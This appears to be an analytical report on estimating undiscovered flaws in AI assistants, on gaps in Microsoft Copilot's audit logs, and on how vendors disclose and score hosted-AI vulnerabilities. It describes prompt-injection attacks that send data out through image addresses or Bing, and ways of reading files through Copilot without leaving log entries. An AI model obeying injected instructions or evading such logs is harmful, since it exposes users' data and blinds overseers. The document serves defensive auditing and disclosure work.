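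*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program runs the software on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. It treated each input as an animal caught by an ecologist, and the input's path through the code as the animal's species. In a test of an image-processing library, the fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours, and 447 paths were each taken by only one input. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below 1 in a million. No input had crashed the program, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance that the next input would cause a crash was also below 1 in a million.

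Such a result covers only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The fuzzer also uses earlier results to choose later inputs, so its progress can speed up suddenly. Ten minutes into the test, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the code's statements after 15 minutes, but it covered 83.3%. AI attackers that learn from one attempt to the next could make a forecast wrong in the same way.

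### What a clean test result allows

When all *n* independent attempts in a test fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the bound.

After 300 clean trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. If the company receives 100,000 emails of the kind tested, up to about 1,000 could succeed without contradicting the test. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials.

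The bound applies only to messages of the kind tested. If the testers randomly sampled ordinary mail, the sample may have contained no attacks, so the result shows almost nothing about how the assistant would handle one. If they drew from a collection of known injections, the bound doesn't cover attacks outside that collection.

The bound fails against an attacker who adapts, because that attacker doesn't choose emails at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the defences every time. A test of 300 random wordings would miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who found it could put it in every email. In Google DeepMind experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, weaker models attacking Gemini 4 Argon failed in all 100 scenarios. By this formula, the attack success rate would be below about 3%, yet Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios when it attacked itself.

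The formula is more useful for failures that nobody is trying to cause. A vendor could use it to estimate an upper limit on how often an assistant attaches the wrong customer's file to a reply, provided the test requests resemble real ones.

### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

Geer recalls that the security writer Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw makes a noticeable difference if a product has six, but almost no difference if it has 6,000.

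In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla fitted mathematical models to the dates when people found flaws. In the simplest model, the rate of discovery at time *t* is *N* × *b* × e^(−*bt*), where *N* is the total number of flaws and *b* reflects how quickly people find them. If the rate falls over time, the shape of the decline gives an estimate of *N*. But Rescorla could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for long periods, in which case the number of flaws would be practically unlimited.

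*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined a more favourable case, the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers had long prioritised security. Of the 140 flaws found over seven and a half years, 87 had been present from the start. Developers repaired 55 of those 87 in the first seven of 15 release periods and 29 in the last seven. The decline was statistically significant but slow, and the median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both products became less vulnerable, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

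None of this proves that few flaws remained, because Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were searching or how skilled they were. Geer describes another method, from biology, that works only if two searches involve the same effort. A biologist catches frogs in a pond for a fixed time and removes them, then hunts for the same time again. If the catches are 78 and 57, the pond originally held about 290 frogs (78² / (78 − 57)).

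The formula can fail when searching improves. Microsoft's monthly fixes rose from 974 in September 2026 to more than 1,400 in October, probably because AI had improved the searching, so the formula would give a negative number. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that people had assumed flaws were sparse mainly because their tools found them slowly. HackerOne sells bug-bounty services, but Microsoft's figures support the point.

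### How often people rediscover a flaw

Rescorla also asked whether a researcher who finds a flaw should tell anyone. Publishing it lets attackers use it against customers who haven't installed the fix, at a cost Rescorla called *C*pub. Keeping quiet carries the risk that a criminal finds the flaw independently and uses it in secret first, which adds a cost *C*priv. If *p* is the chance of such a rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

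*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If the two costs are equal, *p* has to exceed 50%, which is a demanding test for software that customers patch slowly. For a hosted AI feature, the vendor can repair every copy before anyone publishes, so *C*pub is close to zero and even a small chance of rediscovery justifies reporting the flaw to the vendor. Publication may still help attackers find variants.

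Two studies from 2017 estimated how often flaws are rediscovered. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart examined a private collection of flaws unknown to the software's vendors. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would find and disclose one of these flaws was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. Lawfare cautioned that the collection was small and possibly unusual.

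*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported higher rates of rediscovery. In its data, 12.7% of flaws overall had more than one discoverer, and the rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For these two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. The studies probably differ partly because of their data, since a group that collects flaws for secret use has reason to keep the ones that others are unlikely to find.

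AI has made duplicate reports far more common in at least one large project. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the Linux kernel, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) in April that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. Every day, the list received the same flaw from two different people, which he said had never happened before. Linux kernel developers now tell anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as already public, because other researchers tend to find it too, "often on the same day". In May, Linus Torvalds complained that maintainers were spending their time on duplicates, as Tom's Hardware reported.

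These accounts suggest that a flaw that common AI tools can find will not stay secret for years, but they don't provide a rediscovery rate to compare with the figures from 2017. Flaws that only a stronger model can find may stay secret longer. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three publicly available models could find six flaws linked to Anthropic's more powerful Mythos. The best model found two, even though the researchers had told it which file to examine.

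Duplicates from similar AI tools are also weaker evidence that a search is nearly complete. Two people using the same model will tend to find and miss the same flaws, which makes a capture-recapture estimate too low. In HoF-Bench, four searches by the strongest model found 65 of the 95 flaws. One search by each of four different models found 68 on average, and all ten models together found 84 over forty searches. A vendor that kept running only one model would find fewer and fewer new flaws and might wrongly conclude that hardly any were left.

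Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is optimistic that AI can exhaust the supply of undiscovered flaws. In a statement that LWN (2026) reproduced, it reported finding no kind of flaw that people could discover but Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not. It expects defenders to benefit as flaws become easier to find, because attackers have long had the advantage of being able to spend months looking for a single flaw. That benefit depends on vendors repairing flaws as fast as AI finds them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* relays the security firm VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026, in which more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic had reported through its Project Glasswing had led to 126 published CVEs. The difference isn't a count of unrepaired flaws, because a finding may be a duplicate or a mistake, or may concern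 a flaw that never receives a CVE.

### Deciding what counts as one flaw

All these methods need a rule for deciding when two reports concern the same flaw. HoF-Bench gave a model credit only if it identified the same code path, cause, attack conditions and effect. Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one. They also had to count some bundles of repairs as single flaws, and warned that this could make OpenBSD look more secure than it was.

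For a language model's behaviour, the estimate can depend entirely on the rule for deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw, because attackers can keep rewording one idea, as they did in LLMail-Inject. Suppose a help-desk vendor has received 40 reports of prompt injection, each with a different prompt. Good–Turing could give very different results depending on how the vendor groups those reports into flaws.

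| Reports concern the same flaw if they share | Flaws with one report | Chance that the next report is new |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording | 40 | 100% |
| The source of the text and the exit path | 10 | 25% |
| The underlying cause, that the model obeys outside text | 0 | About 0% |

A practical rule is to count two reports as one flaw if the same specific change to ordinary code would stop both. This gives engineers a list they can work through. Everyone involved should agree on the rule, and on how broad a change may be, before the search begins. Otherwise a vendor could choose the rule that gives the most flattering result. In the public Copilot findings, for example, Varonis and Cato both got data out through Bing, and their lists overlap only if that counts as one flaw.

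The model's general tendency to follow instructions in outside text doesn't fit such a list. It is better expressed as a success rate.

Random behaviour also makes the estimate too low, because some injections work almost every time and others one time in 50, which creates a mixture of easy and hard flaws. If every flaw were equally unreliable, the randomness would not distort the estimate, since capture-recapture already allows for flaws that a team misses through bad luck.

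Frequent updates can make the estimate too high. In the earlier example, two teams found 12 and 10 flaws, with 4 in common, which gave an estimate of 30. If the vendor repairs three of the shared flaws before the second team starts, that team finds only 7 flaws, one of which is on the first team's list, and the estimate rises to 12 × 7 / 1 = 84. Delaying the repairs would leave customers exposed, so it is better for both teams to test a frozen copy with the same code, model and filters. For a hosted product, only the vendor can provide that copy.

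The vendor holds most of the data needed for an estimate. It knows how many people reported each flaw and which findings its testing firms had in common, but vendors seldom publish either. A customer could ask how many flaws each team found in two independent tests of the same version, and how many flaws both teams found. These numbers wouldn't help an attacker exploit a particular flaw. The customer should also ask how the vendor decided whether two findings were the same flaw, and whether both teams relied on the same AI tools.

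If only one team tests the product, the vendor can estimate how many flaws remain by planting known weaknesses in a test copy without telling the team. Suppose the team finds 8 of 10 planted weaknesses and 12 real flaws. If the real flaws are equally hard to find, there are about 12 / 0.8 = 15 in total, leaving 3 undiscovered. Planted weaknesses are probably easier to find, though, because someone already knew how to create them, so the number of undiscovered flaws is likely higher.

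## What a customer's audit log shows and misses

When a vendor discloses a flaw, each customer needs to know whether anyone used it against them before the fix, and if so, who did it and which data they took. The customer may have to tell its own clients that someone has their records, and a one-sentence advisory won't help it decide whether to do so. Of the evidence the customer holds, the audit log is the most important.

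### What an adequate record contains

Suppose an outsider's email makes an assistant find a confidential price list and send it out as part of an image's web address. To reconstruct the theft, an investigator would need the employee's question, the items the assistant retrieved, the tools it called, the requests that went to outside addresses, and the assistant's answer. The user name in the log would be misleading by itself, because it would be that of the employee whose question set off the attack. Among the retrieved items, only the email would point to the attacker.

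The table compares these needs with the fields that Microsoft documents for Copilot's audit records.

| An investigator needs | Copilot's documented audit record |
|---|---|
| The user | Included, with the time and the application |
| The prompt | An ID number and a flag for a detected jailbreak, without the text |
| The items retrieved | Each item's name, location and sensitivity label, whether Copilot read, created or changed it, and a flag for a detected injection |
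| The tools called | The name and version of each plugin, without the inputs it received |
| Outbound requests | No field, though the plugin entry shows whether Copilot used web search |
| The answer | An ID number, without the text |
| The model | Its name, version and provider |

The outbound requests missing from the log matter most, because every published attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used one to send the data out. A customer's own network records would be little help. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, they would have shown only an employee's browser contacting Teams or Bing, which browsers in that company probably do all day. The injection flag is useful only when Microsoft's detector catches the injection.

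Microsoft stores copies of prompts and answers outside the audit log, in a hidden folder in each user's mailbox, as Redmond (2026) explains in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*. Investigators with the right permission can also read the text in Activity explorer, a tool in Microsoft's compliance portal, Purview. Microsoft warns that no text appears there for users whose mailboxes are outside Exchange Online, its hosted email service, or for notes that its AI meeting assistant generates. Microsoft says on one page that the audit log captures prompts and responses, which a customer could easily misread as meaning that the log contains their text.

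### How long the records last and what they cost

Microsoft keeps most audit records for 180 days. For customers with its more expensive E5 licence, it keeps records from Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and its sign-in service for a year by default, but still keeps Copilot's for only 180 days. Unless these customers change the setting, an investigator looking back 300 days could see who opened a file directly but not who read it through Copilot.

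An E5 customer can extend the retention period to a year, or to as much as ten years with another paid licence. The users whose activity creates the records must hold the licences. A change applies only to new records, so a customer who extends the period after hearing about a flaw can't keep older records past their original expiry date.

A customer who searched the log on June 11, 2025, the day EchoLeak became public, could go back 180 days, to December 13, 2024. Aim had reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, so the log covered the whole time Microsoft had known about it. If a criminal had used the flaw before December 13, the log would no longer have contained the records of that attack.

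Copilot's audit records are included in Microsoft's standard auditing service at no extra charge. For other companies' AI apps, Microsoft charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days. Reading prompts and answers in its AI monitoring tool requires an E5 licence, according to Microsoft. Auditing is off by default on Microsoft's small-business licences (Bertram, 2026, *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*), so small firms may have no records at all, and turning it on after a flaw is disclosed doesn't recover records of earlier activity.

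### Copilot summaries with no record of the file

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a firm that sells security training and monitoring, was generating entries in Copilot's audit log to test a product when he noticed that some were missing. The log normally listed a file when Copilot summarised it, but if Korman asked Copilot not to link to the file, he still got the summary and the log did not show that Copilot had opened anything. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* says this worked on any file and could also happen by chance.

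The flaw let a dishonest employee read files without leaving evidence, for example before moving to a competitor, though only files the employee could already open. Companies that must keep track of who has seen medical or personal data also had incomplete records, even if all their employees were honest.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft the same day. By July 10, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case tracker still showed staff trying to reproduce the flaw. On August 2, Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would come on August 17 and that he could publish the next day.

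Korman then asked about a CVE. Microsoft first replied that it issues CVEs only when customers have to act, which contradicted its 2024 announcement about cloud services. After Korman pointed this out, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important", below the "critical" level at which the 2024 policy applies. On August 14 it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security vendor Zenity, had already described the problem in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Anyone who saw the talk could have used the method for a year before Microsoft fixed the problem. heise online reported after the fix that Microsoft had told neither the affected customers nor the public, and Microsoft does not appear to have made a public statement since.

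Microsoft's first reason for not issuing a CVE was that customers had nothing to install, but they still had past decisions to reconsider. A company that investigated a departing employee in spring 2025 might have cleared that person because an incomplete log showed no suspicious access, and without a notice it had no reason to look again.

Microsoft does sometimes tell customers about audit log errors that require no action. In a notice reproduced in PUPUWEB's *MC1202962*, Microsoft explained that the log showed one of its email addresses instead of "Microsoft Corporation" as the creator of a default policy. That error could have alarmed an administrator, but it hid nothing, unlike the missing file names, which could have hidden a theft.

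Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. This time the log included the file. The copy of the conversation in the user's mailbox also listed the files Copilot had consulted.

A company that suspects something specific happened before the fix could compare its saved answers with the audit log. If a saved answer describes a document and the matching log entry lists no file, the log is missing an access. This check is practical for one employee over a few weeks, but much harder for a whole company over a year.

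### Missing records in Copilot Studio

Eight weeks after Korman's discovery, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a separate gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how they carried out administrative actions that Microsoft says it logs, waited 24 hours and searched for the records. They found no records of sharing an agent, publishing it, changing how users sign in to it or changing its conversation logging.

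Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, switched off its conversation log and published the new version, all without leaving a record. They could then have stolen data by questioning the agent anonymously from outside the company. Copilot's usual interaction record would also have been missing, because Microsoft creates one only for signed-in users.

Microsoft rated the gap important and had fixed all four kinds of record by early October 2025. In November, Datadog found that two of them were unreliable again. Microsoft worked on another fix. In March 2026 its engineers said they could not reproduce the problem, but Datadog was still seeing it. A log that passes a test can therefore stop recording the same action weeks later.

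### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised anyway

The audit log would have been more useful in a case from early 2026, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324. Many companies attach sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to emails and documents. They can then set a data loss prevention policy, which restricts what people and programs may do with labelled material. Some had set a policy to stop Copilot from processing confidential emails, but Copilot Chat still summarised those in the user's Sent Items or Drafts folder.

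Customers reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft acknowledged it in a notice to administrators on February 3. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" in the notice. Microsoft was distributing a fix by February 10. The site's writer then sent a confidential email about a made-up Project Bunny and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but couldn't disclose the contents, as it should under the policy. The writer also asked Microsoft to publish a report explaining whether the fault had always existed or came from a later change.

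Microsoft told Windows Report that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact" (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*). England's National Health Service, whose support site had carried the notice, told BBC News that the emails stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed, according to GMX.

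These answers address the fear that one employee could read another's mail, but the policy was meant to keep certain emails away from Copilot even when the employee asking was allowed to read them. Prompt injection is a good reason for such a rule, because an attack like EchoLeak steals data that the victim is authorised to see. A company whose inventory listed its confidential mail as closed to Copilot would have been wrong about two folders, because Copilot did not follow the settings there, even though the settings themselves may have remained intact.

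TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in those folders, including messages the user had received from other people.

Customers could investigate this problem if their logs were complete. A Copilot audit record includes the label of each item and details of any policy that blocked access, so an administrator could search for confidential emails that Copilot had read without a block. On February 3, the log went back to August 7, 2025, about when Microsoft had planned to release the email control to all customers. Microsoft had warned that the control would produce no audit records during the preview that began that June. It had also said that the control covered only emails sent on or after January 1, 2025, so Copilot could read older confidential messages even when the control worked as designed.

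### Testing whether the log is complete

Any customer can adapt Datadog's method. A tester creates an account, gives it invented files and emails, and puts a different code word in each. The tester then makes a fixed set of requests and records the time and answer for each. Bertram recommends also putting a unique marker in the prompt, which makes the test easy to find among other users' activity.

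| Request | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Summarise a named file | The file |
| Summarise it without linking to it | The file |
| Answer a question that only one file can answer, without naming the file | The file |
| Summarise an email that a policy protects | The email, its label and the policy that blocked access |
| Answer a question that needs a web search | The entry for web search |
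| Create a document | The new document, marked as created |
| Change an agent's sign-in settings | The matching administrative event |

If an answer contains a code word, Copilot must have read the file it came from, even if the log shows no access. The tester starts a new conversation for each request, because Copilot could otherwise repeat an earlier code word without reopening the file. After at least a day, the tester exports the log and checks whether it records each of these reads. Missing prompt text doesn't count as a failure, because the documented audit record never included it. In Activity explorer, missing text may only mean that the tester lacks permission to read it.

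One missing file proves that the log is incomplete, but a pass only limits how many records are likely to be missing. Suppose a tester makes each of the first three requests ten times for each of ten files, 300 requests in all, and the log lists the right file every time. By the rule for tests without failures, records are probably missing for fewer than about 1% of requests like these. For each kind of request, tested 100 times, the limit is about 3%. Neither figure covers wordings the tester didn't try, and a dishonest employee needs only one that avoids the log. It would be sensible to repeat the test every month and add each newly published way of avoiding the log.

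The test also can't check for files that Copilot read but left out of its answer. These files matter in a theft because the stolen text may go into an image address instead of the visible answer. Comparing the audit log with the copies in users' mailboxes may reveal some of these omissions in everyday use. But Microsoft's software produces both records, so a fault in Copilot could affect both.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" is worth

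Vendors often say that they have no evidence of anyone exploiting a flaw. How reassuring this is depends on whether they would have had evidence if someone had. If *p* is the chance, before anyone looks, that an attacker used the flaw, and *d* is the chance that a search would find signs of such an attack, then the chance of an attack after a search finds nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the starting chance is 20%. The table shows how much a clean search should lower it.

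| Chance that the search would find an attack | Chance of an attack after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 0% | 20% |

A search finds an attack only if the attack left a record, the record survived until someone looked, and the person looking recognises it. If the chances of these were 80%, 50% and 50%, to use invented figures, the search would find only 20% of attacks (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5), and finding nothing would be weak evidence that no attack happened. A real investigator could only estimate these chances, but even a rough estimate shows which step is most likely to fail.

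The audit log could provide almost no evidence of whether anyone had used the gap that Korman found, because using it left no record. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that no specific harm had been described, but one would expect that whether or not anyone had used the flaw. In CW1226324, by contrast, a log search that found no confidential emails would have been fairly good evidence, provided that the log had passed a completeness test.

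EchoLeak and ReLeak fall between these cases. The customer's log should list the attacker's email among the items Copilot retrieved, but also thousands of harmless emails from outsiders. The customer would need the vendor to describe what a malicious email looked like and say whether any data left.

When a vendor says "We are not aware of any exploitation" without describing how it checked, it may have searched two years of outgoing requests, or it may have received no customer complaints.

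### Arguments against fuller logs

People raise things with AI assistants that they might not email to a colleague, such as an illness or a conflict with a manager. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that putting prompts in a general audit log, where administrators could read them, would be a major violation of privacy. It would also make administrators' accounts more attractive to attackers, who could search one log for the company's plans and secrets. Splunk sells software for analysing logs, so it has no obvious commercial reason to want less in them.

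Microsoft reasonably keeps activity records separate from text, so that many administrators can see that an interaction took place but fewer can read what the employee wrote. An employer can also monitor the people who have that access. *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* (Redmond, 2026) describes two new kinds of audit record that track who opens Purview's tools.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros cites another concern, from the law firm Redgrave, that a record of every file Copilot consulted could expand the search for evidence in a lawsuit. The other side could demand all those files, including ones Copilot looked at briefly and didn't use. This is a real drawback, but a company that can't tell which files an attacker's instructions reached may have to assume they reached everything the employee could open.

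Keeping text longer makes both problems worse, so companies need a deliberate rule for how long to keep it. That rule can change without a company noticing. In late October 2026, according to Redmond, Microsoft began removing Copilot conversations from older retention policies that had also covered Teams chats. A company that relied on one of those policies has to create a separate one for Copilot.

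Cost also limits what customers record. Where Microsoft charges by the record, customers pay more to log more, usually for information that nobody will read. Customers with smaller budgets therefore have less evidence after an attack. Pistachio recalls that a US senator criticised Microsoft for charging extra for audit logs, which the senator considered an essential security feature.

Neither privacy nor cost is a strong argument against recording outbound requests. A record could list the time, the tool, the final destination and the amount of data sent, but omit the full address, which in a theft would contain the stolen text. Such a record would reveal much less about an employee than the prompt does. When Microsoft's own servers forward a request, only Microsoft could supply this record.

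## What vendors disclose, and what the law makes them disclose

When stolen data leaves through a vendor's own servers, the customer's log doesn't show it. The customer then depends on the vendor, which may publish a security advisory (a short public notice about one flaw), send a private message or say nothing.

### Reading an advisory

CVE-2026-24307, which Microsoft published on January 22, 2026, is a typical record of a flaw in a hosted AI feature. The table combines the CVE record with Microsoft's advisory.

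| Field | Entry | What a customer can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability | An attacker could obtain data. The EchoLeak and SearchLeak records have the same title |
| Description | One sentence, which blames "improper validation of specified type of input" | Copilot accepted some input without checking that it was of the right kind |
| Weakness type | CWE-1287 | The same phrase, as a category in a public catalogue of weaknesses |
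| Affected version | A dash | There is no version to check |
| Tag | Exclusively hosted service | Customers don't run their own copies |
| Severity | Critical, 9.3 out of 10 | Microsoft considers the flaw very serious |
| User interaction | Required | The victim had to do something, such as open a link |
| Customer action | Not required | Microsoft made a server-side fix |
| Exploited | No | Microsoft knew of no attack |
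| Credit | A Microsoft employee | The company found the flaw itself |

A CVSS score comes with a vector, a line of abbreviations that records the judgements behind the score. Here Microsoft judged that an attacker could seriously alter data as well as read it, although the title and description mention only disclosure. If the attacker could only read data, the scoring formula would give 7.4 instead of 9.3. A customer who read only the description would have no reason to look for altered files or records.

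The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own analysis to CVE records, scored the same flaw 7.5. Its analysts judged that the attacker could not alter data and that the victim didn't have to do anything. So it's unclear from the public record whether this was a zero-click flaw.

The dates in the CVE records and the advisory are not the dates of the fixes. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on January 21, but a reservation date doesn't show when a vendor learned of a flaw either. For EchoLeak, Microsoft reserved a number on April 9, 2025, about three months after Aim had reported the problem. The machine-readable advisory for CVE-2026-24307 gives an "initial release date" of January 13, that month's Patch Tuesday, although its only revision entry is from January 22.

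The advisory leaves out most of what a customer would need to judge its own past exposure:

- the root cause, including which input Copilot failed to check, so a customer can't tell whether agents it has built itself share the weakness
- the dates when the flaw appeared and when Microsoft fixed it, so a customer doesn't know which part of its log to search
- which customers were exposed, which could be all of them or only those with a certain setting
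- how Microsoft established that nobody had exploited the flaw

The US agency CISA added a second entry about exploitation, "none", to the record within two days of publication. In CISA's scheme, "none" means there is no evidence of attacks and no public demonstration of how to carry one out. This is weak confirmation, since CISA doesn't operate Copilot and probably relied on public reports and on Microsoft.

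Outside researchers often publish details that a vendor's advisory omits. Microsoft described SearchLeak in one sentence, while an article by Varonis on the Cloud Security Alliance website explains each of the three weaknesses it combines. When the vendor's own employee finds the flaw, as with CVE-2026-24307, customers can't count on getting a similar explanation.

Other databases copy these records and can make them more confusing. Germany's federal cybersecurity office grouped this flaw with seven others that Microsoft published the same day, and its data file lists all eight products as affected by every flaw. Someone searching that file could conclude that the Copilot flaw also affected Microsoft's network services. Databases also often add an EPSS score, a daily estimate of the chance that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In mid-November 2026, EchoLeak's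 score was about 7%, higher than the scores of 94% of flaws. Microsoft had repaired the hosted service 18 months earlier, so the score could make the flaw seem more urgent than it was.

### When a hosted flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program, which runs the numbering system, authorises many vendors to assign CVEs to flaws in their own products. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all do this, so the company responsible for a flaw usually decides whether to give it a CVE.

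The CVE system was originally designed for installed software. An early version of the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules* distinguished flaws in software that customers install or control from flaws found only in an online service. According to Microsoft, a new rule in 2019 allowed CVEs for cloud flaws that customers or other companies had to help resolve.

The rules have been broader since 2024. Under the current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on August 25, a vendor should publish a flaw and give it a CVE if it could cause significant harm or "requires action or risk assessment" by anyone else. Vendors may not refuse a CVE solely because the flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system. They must add the "exclusively hosted service" tag when every product listed in a record exists only as a hosted service. The ServiceNow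 flaw would not qualify for the tag because some customers run their own copies.

The words "or risk assessment" fit the Copilot log gap that Zack Korman reported in 2025, because customers had past investigations to reconsider. But "should" in these rules means a recommendation, not a requirement, so Microsoft was free not to assign a CVE. The CVE programme is voluntary, and its most severe penalty is withdrawing a company's authority to assign CVEs.

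A finder who disagrees with a vendor has some recourse. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to assign a CVE or doesn't reply within 72 hours, an organisation that supervises vendors must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If so, it must direct another authorised organisation to assign the number. This helps only when someone outside the vendor knows about the flaw.

One of the August 2026 changes could affect how vendors classify prompt injection. Under this change, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability by itself, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A message that only gets past an injection classifier would therefore not normally receive a CVE, while an attack like EchoLeak, which also extracts data, still would. The distinction is sensible, since no classifier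 catches everything. But adaptive attackers usually beat the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, and the rules let the vendor judge whether such a detector is fundamentally ineffective.

The rules also recommend that a record contain enough information to distinguish its flaw from similar ones. SearchLeak's record and the matching one that GCVE lists for May 2026 do not contain enough.

### Three vendors' publication policies

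In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would publish critical cloud flaws even if customers did not have to act on them. It acknowledged that some customers would not want to spend time on such flaws, so it added a column to its public list showing whether customers have to act, which they can use as a filter. In November 2024, Microsoft also began publishing advisories in a standard machine-readable format that customers' software can collect and sort.

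The threshold does not appear to have changed since. Microsoft's June 2026 advisory on SearchLeak still links to the 2024 announcement. In May 2026, Microsoft warned that AI was increasing the number of flaws but said it was not changing its criteria for which ones to fix. Those criteria are separate from its rule about which fixed flaws to publish.

Google Cloud adopted a similar policy in late 2024, as Kovacs reports in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. In practice, Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* also include hosted flaws rated "high", one level below critical, and usually give the date of the fix. One from September 28, 2026 describes a confused deputy flaw in an email tool that let a signed-in attacker read Google's internal files. Google had patched the flaw on June 30.

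The fix date shows when customers stopped being exposed, though not when they started, and how long Google waited to tell them. Six bulletins from September and October 2026 about flaws that needed no customer action were published 47 to 103 days after the fix. If a customer kept logs for 180 days, as Microsoft does for Copilot by default, then after a 103-day delay they could search only the last 77 days before the fix.

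Google, like Microsoft, sometimes says little about whether flaws were exploited. In September 2025, Google Cloud disclosed flaws in Looker Studio, a reporting tool, that allowed unauthorised access to data through several features, including Conversational Analytics, which answers questions about data in plain language. Its bulletin reports "no evidence of exploitation" but doesn't explain how Google looked for it.

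Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses different conditions. According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, a flaw must score at least 4.0 on CVSS and meet at least one of three further conditions: customers have to act, customers need to assess the possible impact, or the flaw will or could become public. These rules could exclude a critical flaw that AWS found and fixed itself, if AWS decided that customers had nothing to assess. AWS's *Vulnerability management* sounds broader, promising disclosure of flaws with "actual or potential customer impact".

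The three policies would probably treat Korman's log gap differently. It fell below Microsoft's threshold for publication. Google's stated policy would not have required a CVE either, although Google might have issued one. Under AWS's conditions, a comparable flaw scoring at least 4.0 should have received a CVE, because customers needed to assess its impact and the finder planned to publish.

### Critical, medium and high at once

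Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium). NVD scored it 7.5 (high) because it made one judgement differently.

For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable system, the CVSS score is the sum of an impact value and an exploitability value, rounded up to one decimal place. Microsoft and NVD both scored the impact at 3.595. Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by four numbers, for the attacker's location, the difficulty of the attack, the access it requires and whether the victim must act. The last number is 0.62 if the victim must act and 0.85 otherwise.

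Microsoft: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835, and 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5

NVD: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887, and 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

Microsoft was right about this, because the victim had to click a link. The record's change history shows that NVD added its analysis on June 8, 2026, four days after Microsoft submitted the flaw and a week before Varonis published the details. NVD's analysts probably had little more than Microsoft's one-sentence description, which doesn't mention a click.

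NVD's scores for other Copilot flaws support this explanation.

| Flaw | Microsoft's score | NVD's score | Did the victim have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 9.3 | 7.5 | Only by using Copilot normally |
| CVE-2026-24307 | 9.3 | 7.5 | Microsoft and NVD disagree |
| SearchLeak | 6.5 | 7.5 | Yes, with one click |

NVD entered the same vector for all three, and Microsoft's descriptions of them are nearly identical apart from the type of weakness. A second score adds little when the scorer has only the vendor's one-sentence description.

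Microsoft's scores also depend on debatable judgements. It decided that EchoLeak's effects reached beyond the vulnerable system but that SearchLeak's didn't, although both attacks took data from a victim's mailbox and sent it out through another Microsoft service. Treating SearchLeak like EchoLeak on this point would have raised its score from 6.5 to 7.4.

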